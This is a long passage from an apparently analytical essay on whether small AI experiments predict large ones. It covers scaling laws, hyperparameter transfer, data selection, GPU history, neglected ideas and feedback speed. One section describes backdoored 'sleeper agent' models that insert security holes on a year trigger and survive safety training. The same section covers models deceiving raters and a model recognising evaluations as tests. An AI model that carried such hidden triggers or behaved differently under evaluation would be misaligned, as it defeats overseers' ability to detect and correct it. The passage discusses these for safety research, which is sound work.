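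Most other changes that Gundlach and his team tested gave a small benefit that was about the same at every size. Gains measured one at a time also didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Multiplying the separate gains gives a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but in the small tests the Transformer with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A laboratory that tests ideas separately and multiplies the gains will probably overestimate the combined benefit.

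Gundlach and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to recognise an important method before using a lot of compute on it, and that some methods might even make small models worse. But their evidence comes from very small models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls it heroic to extend such results across five orders of magnitude, and notes that the growing advantage might change with scale. The LSTMs may also have been disadvantaged because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

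*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for different methods and found them. In that case, the historical record is weak evidence of how common methods that favour large models are among all the ideas researchers could try.

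### Predicting the loss of a large model

Researchers can predict a large model's loss much better than they can predict the effect of one change. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used this scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the avoidable loss, which shrinks as compute grows because b is negative.

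Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If this ratio holds, the improvements still to come after the first run add up to 0.40/(1 − 0.8), or 2.0, so c is 1.70. A run with a million units, six tenfold increases above the first, should then reach

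1.70 + 2.0 × 0.8⁶ = 2.22

The forecast is sensitive to noise. If the third run had given 2.99 instead of 2.98, the same arithmetic would predict 2.31, so an error of 0.01 in one small run changes the forecast by more than 0.08. This is why researchers fit the curve to many runs.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code. It did this by fitting a curve to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without using any results from GPT-4's own training. The prediction was very accurate, but it is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and outsiders don't know how many other forecasts failed.

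Researchers have not agreed on why loss follows such a smooth curve. One plausible idea is that text contains a huge number of patterns, from very common to very rare, and that larger models learn more of the rare ones. Each pattern affects the average loss only slightly, so the average changes smoothly even if a model learns each pattern suddenly. The curve is smooth only when every model is well trained for its size. OpenAI had spent much of the project building training methods that behaved the same way at different scales.

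A benchmark score is harder to predict, even without contamination. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 60%, so steady improvement on individual steps looks like a sudden jump in the score. OpenAI dealt with this by predicting the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier results would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

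Scaling laws can also mislead when researchers fit them to models that are too small. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's researchers concluded in 2022 that model size and data should each grow about tenfold. They trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on over four times as much data, and it performed better with about the same compute. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's formula partly to the small size of the experiments and partly to details such as which weights his team counted toward model size.

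DeepMind's paper had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the program fitting one of its formulas had stopped too early. Margins of error as narrow as those published would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this type of formula closely matches the runs used to fit it, but predicts larger runs less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs.

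A scaling law also assumes that the method stays the same. A company can use one to predict what its current method will achieve with more chips, but it needs new small runs to make predictions for a new method.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A rule called maximal update parametrisation let Greg Yang and his colleagues tune a small model and reuse its settings in a much larger one. It works because they calculated how each setting should change with the network's width.

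A neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the total grows only with the square root of n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes mostly push the total in the same direction, and their combined effect grows with n itself. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, however small the gradient. One training step therefore changes the neuron's output by an amount proportional to

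η × n

If a researcher makes the network 16 times wider and leaves the learning rate η unchanged, each step changes the outputs about 16 times as much and training may fail. Dividing η by 16 keeps the change the same, so a learning rate of 0.008 at a width of 256 would become 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. The first and last layers need different rules, and so do other optimizers. Muon keeps the strength of each update constant, so its learning rate for the middle layers can usually stay the same.

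Small experiments of this kind are more reliable than most, because there is a reason to expect their results to hold. But the theory describes extremely wide networks, and real ones can depart from it. Qiu's team advise caution when the width changes by more than a factor of ten, since a larger study found that the rule can give a learning rate that is too high. They also found that weight decay should shrink as the network widens, although in theory it should stay constant. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate changed with width, though a somewhat wrong rate did little harm in one of its tests, on GPT-2. With Hyperball, the best rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of sizes, compared with two to four for the ordinary methods.

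### Choosing training data

Companies also use small models to decide what text to train larger ones on. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested this practice in a project called DataDecide. They trained models of many sizes, up to one billion weights, on 25 datasets and measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for the largest model. Predictions from models with 150 million weights were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

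With 25 datasets there are 300 possible pairs, so an 80% success rate means about 60 wrong choices. Many of these are probably between datasets that perform almost equally well, so the mistakes matter little. More elaborate forecasts based on scaling laws were no better for the compute they used. Measuring how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it answered correctly, helped. A small model may get almost every hard question wrong whichever dataset it is trained on, but the probabilities can still show which dataset it is learning more from.

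Rankings of datasets probably carry over from small models to large ones because models of different sizes learn many of the same things from a text. A dataset full of spam is bad for all of them. The amount of data can change the ranking, though, because a strict filter might keep only the best tenth of a collection. That is enough for a short run, but a long run would have to repeat it many times. Sachin Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that the best filter for training image models became less strict as compute increased. A small experiment should therefore repeat its data about as often as the full run will.

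One billion weights is also small by commercial standards, so DataDecide doesn't show how well the rankings hold for the largest models. A good choice of data also doesn't guarantee that other choices will carry over to full scale. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers developed a method that didn't carry over cleanly.

### Faults that no safe trial reveals

Every test so far works only if a problem shows up in measurements before it does serious harm. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that AI safety can't rely on this. He reasons that if people can make powerful AI safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, they will probably do so anyway. Most of the remaining danger is then in situations where this process fails, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those.

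The process can fail if the first serious accident is too large to recover from, or if nobody notices a fault, either because the AI system is deceiving people or because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth is particularly worried about training models on human approval, since this rewards them for whatever looks good to raters. Suppose a model has ten faults that raters can see and ten that they can't. If training removes nine of the visible ones, the raters will think 90% of the faults are gone, when only 45% are. More rounds of the same training won't remove the hidden ones.

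As a partial answer, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2023 to deliberately build small models that have the dangerous fault. They called these "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. In a 2024 experiment, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models they tried. Anthropic researchers later found that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave.

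Planting faults in small models allows fast trial and error on a problem that would be dangerous to study at full scale. Some faults also appear without anyone planting them directly. In 2025, researchers found that training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, could make models behave badly on unrelated subjects, and they produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

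The main uncertainty is whether a fault created on purpose resembles one that develops naturally. The hidden behaviour in the 2024 experiment had a clear trigger, and its creators knew what it was. A model that had learned to deceive people during ordinary training might represent its deception quite differently, and the probes might miss it. Small models may also be incapable of some faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which a much weaker model couldn't have done.

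Wentworth assumes that people will fix the faults that trial and error can reveal, but a company in a hurry may ignore them, so work on visible faults could still prevent a disaster. Even so, he seems right that success on visible faults is poor evidence about hidden ones. Model organisms can help only with faults that somebody has thought of.

### What carries over, and how to test the rest

Small-scale results are most dependable when there is a reason for them to hold at other sizes, as with the learning-rate rule, or when researchers have measured them at several sizes and found a steady trend. Large differences between datasets also seem to carry over fairly well. Small gains measured at a single size are much less dependable, as are rankings of options that score close together. A small run is also weak evidence about whether a large one will be stable and about abilities that small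 models don't have.

A laboratory can check a promising change by training models with and without it at increasing sizes. Two runs at a thousandth of the final run's compute and two at a hundredth use 2.2% of that compute in total. Two more at a tenth add another 20%, so a laboratory can run the whole series for only a few changes. It should write down its prediction before each larger run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and keep a record of the predictions that fail.

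That procedure can't find good ideas that a small test has already rejected, because nobody scales those up. To estimate how many it misses, a laboratory would have to try a random sample of its rejected ideas in larger models. If it tried 20 and none helped, the true share of good ideas among the rejects could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a laboratory that had rejected 1,000 ideas, that would be 140 missed improvements.

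## Do neglected approaches succeed once tools make them practical?

A laboratory rarely has the resources to retest its rejected ideas, but sometimes a tool becomes cheap and other people retest them. If poor tools were holding back good ideas, some of the rejected ideas should then start to work.

### Graphics chips and deep networks

The best-known case began with graphics processors, chips made for video games. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights. Each layer of such a network learns, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below. Training was so slow that researchers settled for small models, and the published examples listed in the paper had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

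The researchers used a GTX 280, an Nvidia gaming card with 240 small processors. Moving data onto the card was the main obstacle. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on the calculation. They therefore kept the weights on the card permanently and sent the training examples over in large batches.

The speedup grew with the size of the network. The card processed a small layer 13 times as fast as a dual-core processor, and a layer with 45 million weights 73 times as fast. Processing a million examples with the larger layer took 29 minutes instead of nearly 35 hours. Training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights fell from an estimated several weeks to about a day, or from "progress stalls" to "tolerable" on Dean's scale.

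A year later, in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether researchers had given up on plain networks too early. More complicated methods had long outperformed them on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Plain deep networks were hard to train because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. But perhaps they only needed more training, which would have taken weeks or months on an ordinary computer.

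The team trained plain neural networks by ordinary backpropagation on one GTX 280 graphics card. The best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. It got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, while the best published results were 39 and 40 errors. The card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months.

The record is weak evidence, because a count of 35 errors has a standard error of about six, so a lead of four could easily be luck. A better comparison is with a plain network from 2003, which had a single hidden layer of 800 neurons and made 70 errors, twice as many as the larger network. Both teams trained on distorted copies of the digits, so that the network rarely received the same image twice. Because the method and data were much the same, this comparison isolates what the chip added about as well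 as any in the field's history.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then cut the errors to 31 by combining several networks. They noted that the last substantial improvement by anyone else had come seven years earlier.

### What the chips didn't add

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is a more complicated case. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained its 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, using two GTX 580 gaming cards for five to six days. Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

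If ordinary processors were 40 times slower, as in the digit experiments, each run would have taken about seven months on them. Few people would have started such a run, and nobody could have tried many designs. So the chips were probably necessary, but other things had changed too.

Data was one factor in the 2012 result. ImageNet, released in 2009, was much larger than earlier collections of labelled photographs. But the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same photographs, so data alone can't explain why the winner did better.

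The network also used new methods. Even with 1.2 million photographs, it tended to memorise its training images. Its designers reduced this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step. They also used ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero. In a test on smaller images, a network with ReLU reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older kind of neuron, a speedup separate from any the chips provided.

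These contributions are hard to separate because slow chips were also a reason researchers avoided large datasets. According to Quoc Le and colleagues in *Building High Level Features* (2012), researchers typically shrank both their models and their datasets so that training would finish in a practical time. Most worked with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Large networks have the least advantage on small problems like these, so the experiments researchers had time to run were the least likely to show what large networks could do.

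Deep networks therefore support the claim that good ideas can lose for lack of tools, which Hooker called the hardware lottery. But hardware wasn't the only thing missing in 1990, because some parts of the version that won in 2012 had been developed only a few years earlier.

### A cheap camera

A success story like this has no control group. The closest thing to a natural experiment is a study of the Kinect, a video game camera that Microsoft launched on 4 November 2010.

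The Kinect measured depth and tracked people's movements. Researchers who wanted such data had been using depth cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and had to write most of the software themselves. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of the processing. Within a week of its release, Héctor Martín, a Spanish student, won a $2,000 prize by publishing software that let any computer read its output. Microsoft had built the Kinect as a toy and was surprised by its research uses.

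In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed computer scientists and electrical engineers through their publications from 2007 to 2014. They studied 12,549 researchers who had worked on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 who started afterwards. They compared each group with researchers who had a similar number of publications, range of topics and number of coauthors before the launch. They also matched the newcomers by how closely their coauthors connected them to motion-sensing research.

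| Group | Papers a year, before and after | Matched researchers, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in motion sensing | 1.18 → 1.25 | 1.21 → 1.15 | +9% |
| Newcomers | 1.07 → 1.68 | 1.09 → 1.02 | +65% |

Both groups also broadened their work. Furman and Teodoridis used a program to sort the papers' abstracts into about 50 topics a year. Compared with their matches, the experienced researchers increased their coverage of topics by 8% and the newcomers by 65%. One newcomer who had studied sound waves began detecting seizures in infants from audio and video. Weighting the papers by citations gave similar results, so the researchers weren't just publishing more weak papers.

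The figures for newcomers are probably too high because the study defines a newcomer as someone who published on motion sensing after the launch, and people who publish more papers are more likely to do so. Suppose each paper has a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, whatever the author's interests. Someone who writes ten papers then has about a 40% chance of counting as a newcomer, and someone who writes two has about a 10% chance. The newcomers would look unusually productive even if the Kinect had no effect. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers lowers the estimated effect to 36% but doesn't remove this bias, since prolific researchers also publish more on other topics.

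The 9% figure is much smaller but more trustworthy, because the experienced group is defined by what its members did before the launch. The Kinect was cheaper, easier to use and very well publicised, and Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate these causes.

The study gives fairly good evidence that people try different approaches when a tool becomes cheap, but not that the neglected approaches were better than what they were already doing.

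### A cheaper matrix calculation

A mathematical tool can also revive an idea. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, makes all the directions in an update about equally strong. David Carlson and colleagues had already trained networks with a closely related update in 2015. But calculating that update exactly is slow on graphics chips, and training would require it for every grid of weights at every step.

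Muon's repeated formula, which *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) calls a Newton–Schulz iteration, avoids this because it needs little more than matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics chips do best. The formula also tolerates low-precision numbers, whereas a related optimizer, Shampoo, traditionally needed slower, more precise arithmetic. Muon smooths the gradients over time before applying the formula, which worked better than the reverse order used in a 2022 predecessor. In this case, developers rewrote the neglected idea to suit existing chips instead of building a chip for it.

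A rough calculation shows why this is affordable. For a grid of n by m weights, with m the smaller number, each repetition of the formula takes at most about 6nm² operations. Training the same grid on a batch of B tokens takes about 6nmB. With five repetitions, the extra work as a share of the total is

5 × 6nm² / 6nmB = 5m/B

The speedrun's early models had m = 768 and batches of about 524,000 tokens, so the extra work was about 0.7%. For a much larger model with m = 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, the extra work would be only 0.5%, because developers of larger models also use larger batches.

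In practice, the formula can require more computation. *DMuon* (2026) points out that the amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the grid, and that the formula is poorly suited to the usual way of training large models, which splits each grid across many chips. The formula needs the whole grid, so the chips have to exchange pieces or repeat each other's work.

Muon also needed changes before it worked at scale. Moonshot's researchers added weight decay and adjusted the size of each update to match AdamW's. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 adjust the update size in nearly the same way. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) repeats Moonshot's finding that Muon is twice as efficient as AdamW, though more careful comparisons have found smaller gains.

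A formula that took little compute may not have been enough by itself. Researchers had proposed many optimizers and exaggerated the benefits of most, so another paper would probably have attracted little attention. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying, about claims for new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." The contest gave Muon a quick public test against a baseline that many people had tuned.

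### Training a language model without gradients

Evolution strategies are older than either backpropagation or graphics chips. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them in Berlin in the 1960s, partly to find better shapes for physical objects. To train a network this way, a program makes n copies of it, adds a small random change σεᵢ to the weights of each copy and gives each one a score Rᵢ. It then moves the original weights θ towards the changes that scored well:

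θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step. The program uses only the scores, so it never needs a gradient. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used the method to train small networks to play video games and control simulated bodies, spreading the work over up to 1,440 processor cores. But most people thought the method was hopeless for networks with billions of weights.

A good argument supports that belief. Sampling 30 random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions should provide almost no information about the best direction. The cosine similarity between the best direction and the best estimate of it from 30 samples would typically be about √(30 / 7,000,000,000), or 0.00007.

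In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion weights. They used only 30 copies of the model per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had often used thousands. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, their method beat two standard forms of reinforcement learning at every model size they tested.

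Better tools explain part of this. Companies have worked hard to make language models run quickly, and evolution strategies only require running the model. They also use less memory than backpropagation because the program doesn't have to store intermediate results. But neither advantage answers the argument about directions. A plausible explanation is that pretraining leaves a model close to many good solutions, so a large share of random changes are informative. If so, the idea became practical mainly because of the pretrained model, which didn't exist when people formed their low opinion of the idea. Countdown is a narrow test, so success on it is weak evidence that evolution strategies would replace reinforcement learning for commercial models.

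### Proofs about software

Computer scientists have known since the 1960s how to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this would never become routine, because proofs about real programs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them or find their mistakes.

Later, programs could check proofs in place of human readers, but people still had to write the proofs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years, and only a few critical systems were worth that much work.

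In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Formal verification may be the clearest case of a neglected approach succeeding, because the idea hardly changed and had lacked cheap labour.

The comparison with seL4 still exaggerates the change, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the code does everything in its specification and nothing else. Some of the new proofs show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. People also have to decide which properties are worth proving, and a proof checker can't detect a bad choice.

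### Ideas that got their tools and lost

All of these cases are successes, and people remember them for that reason. The history of graphics chips also contains failures.

Raina and colleagues used graphics cards to greatly speed up two fashionable methods, deep belief networks and sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. Sparse coding ran 5 to 15 times as fast after they redesigned the algorithm to suit the card. But the networks that went on to win did not use unsupervised pretraining, the kind of training that deep belief networks use. Within a year, Cireşan and his team had used the same model of card to beat pretrained networks without it, and AlexNet didn't use it either.

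Le's team tested learning without labels at an even larger scale. They trained a network with about a billion connections on ten million images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. One of its neurons learned to respond to cats. After further training with labels, the network also set a record on a version of ImageNet with 22,000 categories. But later that year, AlexNet's results, achieved with two gaming cards, convinced most researchers to train on labelled images from the start.

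Programs made of logical rules also had their own hardware, including commercial machines in the 1980s. Japan's government spent more than $400 million over ten years on its Fifth Generation project, which built parallel computers for logic programming. The project ended in 1992 without producing much that Japanese computer companies wanted. Logic programming had special chips, a language, trained staff and long-term funding, so a lack of tools can't be the main reason it lost.

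Some of these failures weren't final. Learning without labels eventually succeeded with a different kind of data, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. The idea behind sparse coding returned in sparse autoencoders, with mixed results. The verdict on an approach can therefore change over time, even after it has failed with the tools it needed.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. Researchers who try an old method on a new chip and get a poor result rarely write a paper about it, so the published record has the same bias towards success as Krauss's list of discoveries.

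### The streetlight effect

A cheap tool can also lead researchers away from better ideas. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested a similar effect in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using an online game with 180 players.

Players in groups of five looked for gems behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz (the least valuable gem), a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The players chose a mountain in turn, learned what everyone had found, and then chose again. Players who picked the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some of the 720 rounds, the researchers revealed what was behind one mountain before anyone chose.

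Revealing a diamond helped players, and revealing a topaz made no measurable difference. But revealing a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups shown a ruby were 56% less likely to find one than groups given no information. They also earned about 5% less.

The players may have been acting in their own interest. Suppose the gems are worth 0, 6 and 15, with chances of 70%, 10% and 20%, and everyone knows where one of the 6s is. A player who explores a hidden mountain instead can expect 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 in the first period, which is 2.4 less than the known gem. Exploring also brings a 20% chance of finding a 15, which would add 9 in the second period, so the expected gain is 1.8. A selfish player should therefore stay with the 6. But all five players could use the discovery, so the expected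 gain to the group is 5 × 1.8, or 9.

If the players have one accurate piece of information and everyone follows their own interest, each player earns 12 over the two periods. With no information, they would spread out over all five mountains and earn 14.6 each on average.

Because competition forces people to look elsewhere, the effect weakened when a mountain gave a reward only if at most three people chose it, and disappeared when only one person could benefit from each mountain.

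Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for the effect in medical research. In 1982 researchers found a moderately strong link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead, and researchers didn't identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, the early leads were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

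Across thousands of diseases, an early lead of moderate promise made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early leads had been weak, and delayed breakthroughs by an average of 2.8 years. The diseases might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also made a comparison based on genes that humans share with mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because the experiments cost less, and for some diseases the genes happen to be more promising than for others. This comparison gave similar results. One weakness is that the score for a gene's promise depends partly on how many publications support it, so a gene can score higher just because more people have studied it.

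These findings are compatible with the Kinect study, even though a cheap tool there led people to work on more topics. The Kinect made a whole range of experiments cheaper without showing which would succeed, while the ruby made one known option attractive without making the others easier to explore. Graphics chips may have had both effects, first making many kinds of experiment cheaper and then, through AlexNet, showing researchers an option that worked well. If something much better than today's networks exists, AlexNet's success could be delaying its discovery.

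Fast experiments should reduce this danger. In the example, a player who finds a 15 can use it for only one more period. With a third period, the expected gain from exploring would double to 3.6, which is more than the loss of 2.4, so even a selfish player would explore. A researcher whose experiments take a day instead of a month has many more periods to benefit from a discovery.

### A fair sample of abandoned ideas

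To find out how often neglected ideas deserve another chance, researchers would need a list that doesn't depend on how the ideas turned out. They could build one from old papers, because authors often say that a method is promising but too slow. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2010 that it was "next to impossible" to train big plain networks on ordinary processors. Researchers could use a language model to search a given year's papers for such statements, then draw a random sample from the results. The sample would still miss ideas that nobody wrote down.

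The researchers would also have to define success before testing anything. An old idea should have to beat the current standard method on the same hardware, with equal effort spent on tuning both. Running faster than it used to isn't enough, because a new chip speeds up competing methods too. The researchers would also need a rule for ideas that return in a different form, as sparse coding did. Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which ideas were old.

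Finally, the sample needs a comparison group of new ideas that never lacked tools. If old ideas succeed 3% of the time, about as often as the changes that Karpathy's agent tried, then neglect hasn't hidden anything special. Suppose the true rates are 10% for neglected ideas and 3% for new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

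(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.10 − 0.03)² ≈ 190

ideas in each group. AI agents could test that many on small models. They may remember from their training data which old ideas later succeeded, so people would have to draw the sample and write the instructions without the agents' help. Any idea that works only in large models would still count as a failure.

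## Does faster feedback help researchers learn?

Running more experiments gives researchers more results, but they may learn more or less from each one. A short wait for results may help them learn, because they still remember what they were trying to find out, but it may also tempt them to try things without thinking. There are experiments on both possibilities, though hardly any involved AI researchers.

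### A two-hour wait

In the 1960s, programmers usually handed in a program and collected the output hours later. Newer time-sharing systems let many people use one computer from their own terminals and get answers almost at once. These systems cost more, and critics thought they would make programmers lazy and careless.

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) reported the first known controlled comparisons. In one, twelve professional programmers each wrote two programs, one to calculate the values of algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every run.

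| Average per programmer | Immediate answers | Two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: debugging time | 34.5 hours | 50.2 hours |
| Maze: debugging time | 4.0 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Algebra: computer time | 1,266 seconds | 907 seconds |
| Maze: computer time | 229 seconds | 191 seconds |

Debugging time included time spent waiting for answers. About four waits would account for the whole difference on the maze, and about eight for the difference on algebra, so these figures don't show that immediate answers helped anyone think better. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson complained that an early report of the experiment didn't discuss what its numbers meant.

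The algebra result also depends on one person. The slowest programmer took 170 hours, and the spread of times in each group implies that this person was in the group with the two-hour wait. Without that programmer, the group's average would be about 26 hours, less than the average with immediate answers. The maze result depends less on one person, because the average is still 9.6 hours without the slowest programmer. Overall, the difference in debugging time was statistically significant at the 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for coding skill.

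A smaller experiment with nine trainees is more informative, because the waits usually lasted minutes. In the slower condition, trainees had to leave the system after every attempt to run their program. They took an average of 4.7 hours to debug a sorting program, compared with 0.7 hours for those who could keep working. On a harder puzzle, the averages were 13.6 and 9.2 hours. Sackman and colleagues note that the gap was much larger than the waiting time. They suggest that people who can keep going don't have to "warm up" and recall the problem each time. But with so few trainees, a difference in debugging time this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

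The two experiments gave opposite results for computer time. The professionals used 17–28% less of it when they had to wait, perhaps because they checked their work more carefully before each run, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The trainees used three to ten times more when they had to wait. The difference matters to an AI laboratory that is short of chips, but these experiments don't show which pattern would apply to its staff.

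The differences between people were larger than the differences between conditions. The slowest programmer took 170 hours on the algebra task and the fastest took 6, which became a famous ratio of 28 to 1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that this ratio mixes people who had to wait with people who didn't. Within one condition, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. It falls to 9.5 to 1 without the programmers who chose assembly language, which is harder to write because it is close to the machine's own instructions. In data from 61 software experiments or parts of experiments, the slower half of a group typically took about twice as long as the faster half. Even this twofold difference is usually larger than the difference between two experimental conditions, so in a small study a few slow people can easily look like an effect of slow feedback.

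### An extra half-second

Debugging has a clear end point, but much research involves looking through data without knowing what is there. Liu and Heer (2014) studied this kind of work in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*. They asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two large datasets, one of 140 million American flights and one of 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service. Participants viewed the data in linked charts, where moving the mouse over a bar in one chart highlighted the matching records in the others.

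Each person explored one dataset at normal speed and the other with an extra half-second delay on most operations. Nobody told them about the delay. They had up to 30 minutes for each dataset and described their thoughts aloud. The researchers sorted these comments into categories such as observations, generalisations and hypotheses.

With the delay, people spent about as long on the task but explored less of the data. They made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute, including fewer generalisations that drew on several charts. They also moved less often between observing something and asking or guessing what it meant. A likely reason is that updates arriving within about a tenth of a second blend into continuous motion. One participant compared the fast version to "a nice movie". With a half-second delay, people have to remember one picture while they wait for the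 next.

People who had the delay in their first session also made observations at a lower rate in their second, after the researchers had removed it. Liu and Heer mention a similar finding by Brutlag about web search. An extra delay of 0.3 seconds led people to search less, and they continued to search less for days after the speed returned to normal. People may therefore keep the habits they form with slow tools when they get faster ones.

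Liu and Heer didn't score the quality of the observations or require participants to check them, so a false pattern counted as much as a real one. Someone who notices more patterns in the same data will probably notice more coincidences too. The experiment supports using fast tools to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show that people reach more correct conclusions with them.

Experienced researchers may lose more from delays than these participants did. In a doctoral thesis on similar tools, Battle (2017) found that delays affected people's strategies more when they already knew the subject.

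Of these experiments, this one is the most like interpretability research, where someone browses features or activations that a computer has already recorded. It also fits Carlini's experience that his productivity drops when he waits more than about a second. But it provides little evidence about the difference between a one-hour training run and a one-week run, since people do other work during both.

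### When waiting makes people plan

Delays can also improve how people work. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne with the 8-puzzle, in which players slide eight numbered tiles into order within a small frame. When players had to type a command for each move instead of pressing a key, they planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. In a related experiment, players who were locked out for four seconds after each move also moved the tiles less and worked out more of the solution in their heads.

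Using fewer moves is valuable when each move is expensive, as a large training run is. But the puzzle's rules are simple enough for players to work out exactly what a move will do, which AI researchers usually can't do with a change to a network. Researchers can catch a bug or an unfair comparison by thinking longer before the run starts, but they still need the run to find out whether the idea works.

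In other tasks, delays make little difference. Sheldon and colleagues found that delays of up to several seconds didn't significantly affect how well people played the strategy game *Warcraft III*. Liu and Heer think this is because players win mainly by understanding the situation and choosing a strategy, which takes much longer than a few seconds. Choosing a research project is probably similar, in that loading charts faster wouldn't improve the choice.

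Doing a task well with feedback is also different from learning to do it without feedback. A researcher could find a good learning rate by trying 50 values and learn nothing about why it was good. Neither Sackman and colleagues nor Liu and Heer tested people afterwards on new problems without feedback, so their experiments can't show whether instant feedback improves people's judgement or makes them dependent on it. The NanoGPT hobbyist found explaining results most instructive, and that takes time even when runs are short. A researcher can get some of the benefit of planning without the delay by writing down a prediction before looking at the result.

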